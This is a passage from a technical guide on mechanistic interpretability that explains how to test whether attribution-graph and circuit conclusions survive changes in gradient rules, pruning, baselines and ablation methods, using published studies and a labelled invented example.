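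The scores don't always improve when other measures of quality do, either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compares two ways of selecting features from a Gemma-2-2B graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The automatic method selected 458 features and scored 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on replacement. A manual selection of 21 features scored 0.70 on completeness and 0.30 on replacement.

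They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states, by suppressing features of the original state and amplifying features from the Dallas graph. The automatic selection succeeded for 40 states and the manual one for 38, despite the large gap in their replacement scores. In both cases, the suppressed features came from the automatic method. Selecting about 100 features by influence alone succeeded for only 6 states. Many influential features may have concerned capitals in general, which would not help to switch from one state to another. Influence correlates with the effects of ablation, as the previous section described, but a feature with high influence does not necessarily determine which answer the model gives.

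### Compare the weights before the graphs

To find out whether a linearisation rule matters, it is best to compare the unpruned, signed weights first and the pruned graphs second. The two comparisons can disagree:

| Unpruned weights | Pruned graphs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | Some edges are close to the cutoff |
| Different | Similar | Absolute values or normalisation hide the difference |
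| Different | Different | The rules disagree, and pruning may enlarge the disagreement |

The second row is the easiest to miss. Suppose two rules give an edge the weights +0.119 and −0.091, as with the SiLU neuron discussed earlier, and the target's other inputs have an absolute total of 1. The edge's shares are then 0.11 and 0.08, so both pruned graphs would probably include it.

A practical way to compare the graphs is to list every edge that survives pruning under either rule and look up its weight in both unpruned graphs. An edge missing from one pruned graph may have had nearly the same weight in both graphs before pruning.

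The comparison also needs the same nodes under both rules. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute incoming edges only for the nodes that currently seem most influential, and treat the rest as errors. The program can then explore different nodes under each rule, so that the graphs differ before pruning starts. Fixing the list of nodes in advance and computing their edges under both rules avoids this.

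## Checking whether a circuit conclusion survives other choices

When two rules give different weights, a researcher has to decide whether the difference matters for their claim. The six steps below turn the claim into a version that does not depend on one set of choices.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Write the claim as one of four kinds | Reasoned advice |
| 2. Record every setting | Published recommendation |
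| 3. Change one setting at a time, then combine changes | Tested on neuron rankings, pruning thresholds and circuits of whole heads and MLP layers |
| 4. Compare the unpruned weights | Tested on neuron rankings, reasoned advice for edges |
| 5. Intervene where the settings disagree | Tested practice for heads and neurons |
| 6. Report what held and what did not | Published recommendation, followed in part |

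The sequence as a whole is based on reasoning, since none of the studies described so far rebuilds a full attribution graph with each gradient rule changed in turn. Yao and colleagues compared neuron rankings, Parekh varied only the pruning, and Arora and colleagues judged their three edge scores by ablating neurons. These studies therefore don't show how often a single edge changes sign when the gradient rule changes.

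### Four kinds of claim

Most conclusions from an attribution graph are of one of these kinds:

- A node matters, meaning that changing it changes the output.
- An edge exists, meaning that the source affects the target without passing through another node.
- An edge has a sign, so the source either raises or lowers the target.
- A path carries the behaviour, meaning that blocking this route removes much of the effect.

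A high rank supports only the first kind of claim, and a claim about a path needs a test that blocks the path. Yao and colleagues gave a neuron its activation from the other sentence and measured how far the model moved towards the other verb. They then repeated this while keeping one attention head's value input from that position as it was in the original run. If changing the neuron moves the model by 10% without the block and by 3% with it, 7 percentage points of the effect pass through that head.

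It helps to write the claim as a prediction about an intervention, stating which unit changes, what value it takes, what stays fixed and what the experimenter measures. Two rules that predict the effect of the same intervention estimate the same quantity, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Rules that predict the effects of different interventions should often disagree.

| Comparison | Same quantity? | Meaning of a disagreement |
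|---|---|---|
| RelP and IG, same baseline and target | Yes | At least one estimate is wrong |
| Direct and total effect | No | Other nodes carry part of the influence |
| Zero baseline and another prompt as baseline | No | The unit is also active on the other prompt |
| Frozen and free denominators, both used to predict an ordinary ablation | Yes | At least one estimate is wrong |
| Frozen and free denominators, each used for a matching ablation | No | The source changes the scale of the stream |

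The last two rows describe the same pair of rules and differ only in the intervention that each rule is meant to predict.

Two graphs of the same prompt can differ without either being wrong, because they may explain different outputs. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built one graph per prompt to explain the next token and another to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token graph always changed the next token but lowered the score only to 102.

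The two graphs differ because they were built to answer different questions, and the interventions support both, though the separation was clearer in some cases than in others. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the probe's graph left the score about the same, so the intervention does not support that graph.

### Recording the settings

A record of these choices should cover attention, normalisation, the MLP rule, the stop-gradient, the baseline and the target. It can be short, as it is for *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that automatically describes attribution graphs. ADAG treats SiLU and softmax as constant multipliers, stops gradients through the query and key paths, halves gradients at products, and starts the backward pass from the sum of the top logits.

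Users of the circuit-tracer library inherit several of these choices. The table combines the description by Hanna and colleagues with the library's documented options.

| Setting | What the library does | Documented alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Freezes them | None |
| Normalisation scaling | Freezes it | None |
| Earlier MLP outputs | Stops the gradient | None |
| MLP rule | Uses transcoders | Other sets of transcoders, per-layer or cross-layer |
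| Target | Up to 10 likely next tokens | More or fewer tokens, or a function of the logits such as a difference |
| Size of the graph | Up to 7,500 feature nodes, then pruning | Any limit and any thresholds |
| Interventions | Iterative patching | Constrained or direct-effects patching |

The documented options let users change the question and the units, but not the three restrictions on the gradient. Testing those restrictions probably requires editing the code, which is open source. Hanna and colleagues list attribution from attention patterns among the features they would like to add. The defaults and command-line options come from a fork's documentation for version 0.5.0, so the official release may differ.

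The record should also include the software version and the pruning values. The example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper keeps 95% of edge influence, while the documented default is 98%. According to the release notes from Decode Research, which now maintains the library, version 0.3.1 fixed a bug that made some error nodes and their outgoing edges too large. The bug affected skip transcoders, which have an additional linear connection from input to output. A graph made before the fix could differ from a later one even with otherwise identical settings.

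### Measuring agreement

Three measures cover most comparisons of unpruned weights between graphs with the same nodes.

**Top-k overlap.** The Jaccard index is the overlap measure that Parekh applied to pruned graphs. For two lists of length k with s shared items, it is

J = s / (2k − s).

When Yao and colleagues compared RelP with IG, the two top-50 lists shared 44 neurons. That is 88% of each list, but the index is lower, J = 44 / (100 − 44) = 0.79, because it divides by the number of distinct neurons in the two lists combined. Their direct and unrestricted rankings have an index of 0.72 for the top 50 and 0.21 for the top 1,024. An index of 0.21 is still far above chance, since the two lists of 1,024 share 356 neurons, and two random lists of that length from Pythia-1b's 131,072 MLP neurons would share about 8.

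Spearman's rank correlation compares how two graphs rank their edges by absolute weight. In a graph with a million edges, nearly all have weights close to zero, and their order can dominate the result. Including only edges in either graph's top-k list avoids this, but it also lowers the correlation, because an edge that is in only one list must have changed rank. The value is therefore useful mainly for comparison with others computed the same way.

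**Sign agreement** is the share of edges with the same sign under both rules. Random signs would agree half the time. Edges that are exactly zero under one rule need a separate count, because freezing attention can produce many of them.

These measures can miss a change in the edge that a claim is about. If 98 of 100 signs match, that edge may be one of the other two, so the researcher should always check it individually. All three measures also ignore scale, so a claim about the size of an effect requires comparing the weights directly.

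### How much do circuits vary anyway?

An overlap of 0.79 between the results of two rules is hard to interpret without knowing how much the results vary under a single rule. Rewording the prompt changes the graph even under the same rule, and the size of that change gives a noise floor for judging the differences between rules.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for circuits that describe a whole dataset. They used EAP-IG to find connections between attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were completing names, subject–verb agreement and continuing a range of years. They resampled the prompts in each dataset 100 times with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and repeated the whole analysis on each sample. They also tried newly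 generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared edges, if circuits were equally large | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 72% | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 88% | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 0.15 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Surprisingly, resampling changed the circuits more than entirely new data did. One possible reason is that a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, so the scores are averages over fewer distinct examples. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

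Part of the variation across prompts comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of each edge on each prompt by intervening on it. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half their mean, while for attribution patching scores it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 25 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 20% if the two are equal.

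They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own average of 0.561 is well below that. They proposed the threshold for resampled datasets, so it does not establish whether an overlap of 0.79 between RelP and IG is good enough.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so there is no dataset to resample. Lindsey and colleagues note that such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A reasonable substitute for resampling is to write 20 prompts that should use the same mechanism, build a graph for each with the same settings, and match nodes by feature and token role rather than position, because rewording can shift positions. This suggestion is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

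The researcher should then compare the rules prompt by prompt. Suppose an edge's weight has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 20 prompts, and switching the rule lowers it by 0.2 on every one. The difference is smaller than the ordinary variation but is clearly due to the rule. This paired comparison shows whether a difference is systematic, but the researcher still needs the noise floor to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

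### Separating error from a change of question

Méloux and colleagues also tried seven combinations of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven. The lowest index for continuing a range of years was 0.086, which they describe as almost no overlap. But that circuit had 10 edges and the median circuit had 28, so the index could not have exceeded 10/28 = 0.36. An index of 0.086 implies that the two shared 3 edges. Another circuit had an index of only 0.571 although all 16 of its edges were in the median circuit. Comparing equally long lists of edges prevents differences in circuit size from lowering the index.

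The seven combinations also mix both sorts of disagreement. Some change only the gradient estimate, while others replace activations with an average instead of values from another prompt, which changes the question. Subject–verb agreement gives the cleanest comparison, because three of the circuits differ from the median circuit only in the gradient estimate:

| Gradient estimate | Edges | Shared with the 25 edges of the median circuit | Jaccard index |
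|---|---|---|---|
| At one prompt only (attribution patching) | 18 | 15 | 0.536 |
| Averaged while moving the activation | 24 | 17 | 0.531 |
| Averaged over the two prompts | 16 | 15 | 0.577 |

The counts of shared edges follow from the published sizes and indices. The estimates disagree about the same quantity, so some of them must be wrong about some edges. But much of the low overlap comes from circuit size. These circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, so the comparison may be weak evidence about circuits that work well.

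### The ablation is a choice too

The interventions meant to settle a disagreement have their own settings. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, before attribution graphs came into wide use, by retesting published circuits. One was the GPT-2 Small circuit for prompts like "Alice and Bob went to the store". The original researchers had replaced everything outside that circuit with average activations and recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name.

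Small changes to the test changed that score substantially. Ablating individual edges instead of whole nodes raised it, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of averages generally lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. The score also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit could match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

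Even the order of averaging and dividing changes the result. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the average preferences gives 2/2.5 = 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave a higher figure for the real circuit.

Whether an edge belongs in the circuit can also depend on the ablation method, as a tiny transformer with a known program shows. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one edge carries only information about token positions. Replacing that edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge seems unnecessary. If the value is set to zero instead, the position information is lost and the edge seems essential.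 Both results are correct, so a claim that an edge matters is incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value.

Later work has not removed this dependence. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, still describes faithfulness tests with zero, mean or resampled values. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits found using an overall average and a separate average for each position on the year-range task. The two circuits had 28 and 33 edges but shared only 14, and switching from the overall average to position averages raised the circuit error from 0.19 to 0.41.

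A conclusion can also depend on the threshold for success. Yao and colleagues found that the agreement circuit shrinks during training, using a threshold of 50% necessity and sufficiency. At 70%, the number of neurons needed in Pythia-1b rises again at the last checkpoint. They think this is because the final circuit relies on additional neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. They report this exception along with the general trend, which satisfies step 6.

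### An invented case

The model, claim and numbers in this example are invented. A model with GELU neurons completes "Rome is in Italy. Kyoto is in" with "Japan". A researcher builds a graph from its neurons and concludes that the Kyoto neuron directly excites the "say Japan" neuron, and that a neuron for the pattern "X is in" also excites it.

Step 1 splits this sentence into the claim that a path carries the behaviour and the claim that an edge has a positive sign. In steps 2 and 3, the researcher records the original settings and changes them. The original graph freezes attention, normalisation and the GELU gates, stops the gradient at MLP outputs, and uses a zero baseline. The target is the input to the "say Japan" neuron, which is 3 without its bias. The table includes a third source, a neuron that responds to places in Japan.

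| Change from the original settings | Kyoto neuron | "In Japan" neuron | Pattern neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.60 | +2.10 | +0.08 |
| Normalisation free | +0.51 | +1.95 | −0.04 |
| Attention free | +0.62 | +2.10 | +0.90 |
| Normalisation and attention free | +0.53 | +1.95 | +0.48 |
| Ordinary GELU slope | +0.60 | +2.10 | +0.08 |
| Gradient continues through MLPs | +2.28 | +2.10 | +0.08 |
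| Ordinary GELU slope, gradient continues | +2.47 | +2.10 | +0.08 |
| Baseline from the prompt with "Cairo" | +0.57 | +2.00 | 0 |

Six settings with two options each give 64 combinations, so it is more practical to make the single changes first and then combine those that could plausibly interact. Here the ordinary GELU slope changes nothing by itself, because no GELU lies between source and target when the gradient stops at MLP outputs. That row is therefore not evidence of robustness, as the slope matters only when the gradient continues through the MLPs. Attention and normalisation also interact. Adding their separate effects on the pattern neuron would give +0.78, but changing both together gives +0.48, because what the head copies also increases the norm of the residual stream.

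In step 4, the researcher checks the three edges directly, because rank correlations would mean little for so few. The Kyoto edge is positive on all 20 reworded prompts with the original settings. The pattern edge is positive on 12 and negative on 8, so its sign was already doubtful before any rule changed.

The Kyoto neuron's score rises from 0.60 to 2.28 when the gradient continues. The first score measures a direct effect and the second a total effect, so the difference isn't an error, but it contradicts the word "straight". The scores of 2.28 and 2.47 estimate the same quantity, so at least one must be wrong. In a larger graph, Zhang and Wang's reliability score could help choose which estimates to check.

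For step 5, the researcher removes the Kyoto neuron while holding attention and the denominators fixed. The "in Japan" neuron's input falls from 2.0 to 0.4, and the target's input falls by 2.42. Both estimates were slightly off. With the "in Japan" neuron also held fixed, the target's input falls by only 0.60, so about three quarters of the effect passes through that neuron. The proportion is nearly the same when attention and the denominators are allowed to change: the target's input falls by 2.3, or by 0.5 with the "in Japan" neuron held fixed.

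The pattern neuron has to be tested with attention free to respond. Removing the neuron with attention and all other neurons held fixed, but with the denominators free, raises the target by 0.04. When attention can respond as well, the target falls by 0.40. Changing only the neuron's contribution to the head's query lowers the target by nearly as much, so the neuron acts mainly by directing attention to "Kyoto". It scores 0 with the "Cairo" baseline because the pattern is the same in both prompts and so can't explain why the model ranks "Japan" above "Egypt".

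All of these tests measured the "say Japan" neuron rather than the model's output, so the researcher also has to drop the words "the answer". The remaining claim for step 6 is: "On this prompt, the Kyoto neuron raises the 'say Japan' neuron, mostly through a neuron for places in Japan. The Kyoto neuron's direct edge was also positive under every setting tried and on 20 rewordings of the prompt. The pattern neuron raises the 'say Japan' neuron by changing attention, and the sign of its direct edge depends on how normalisation is treated."
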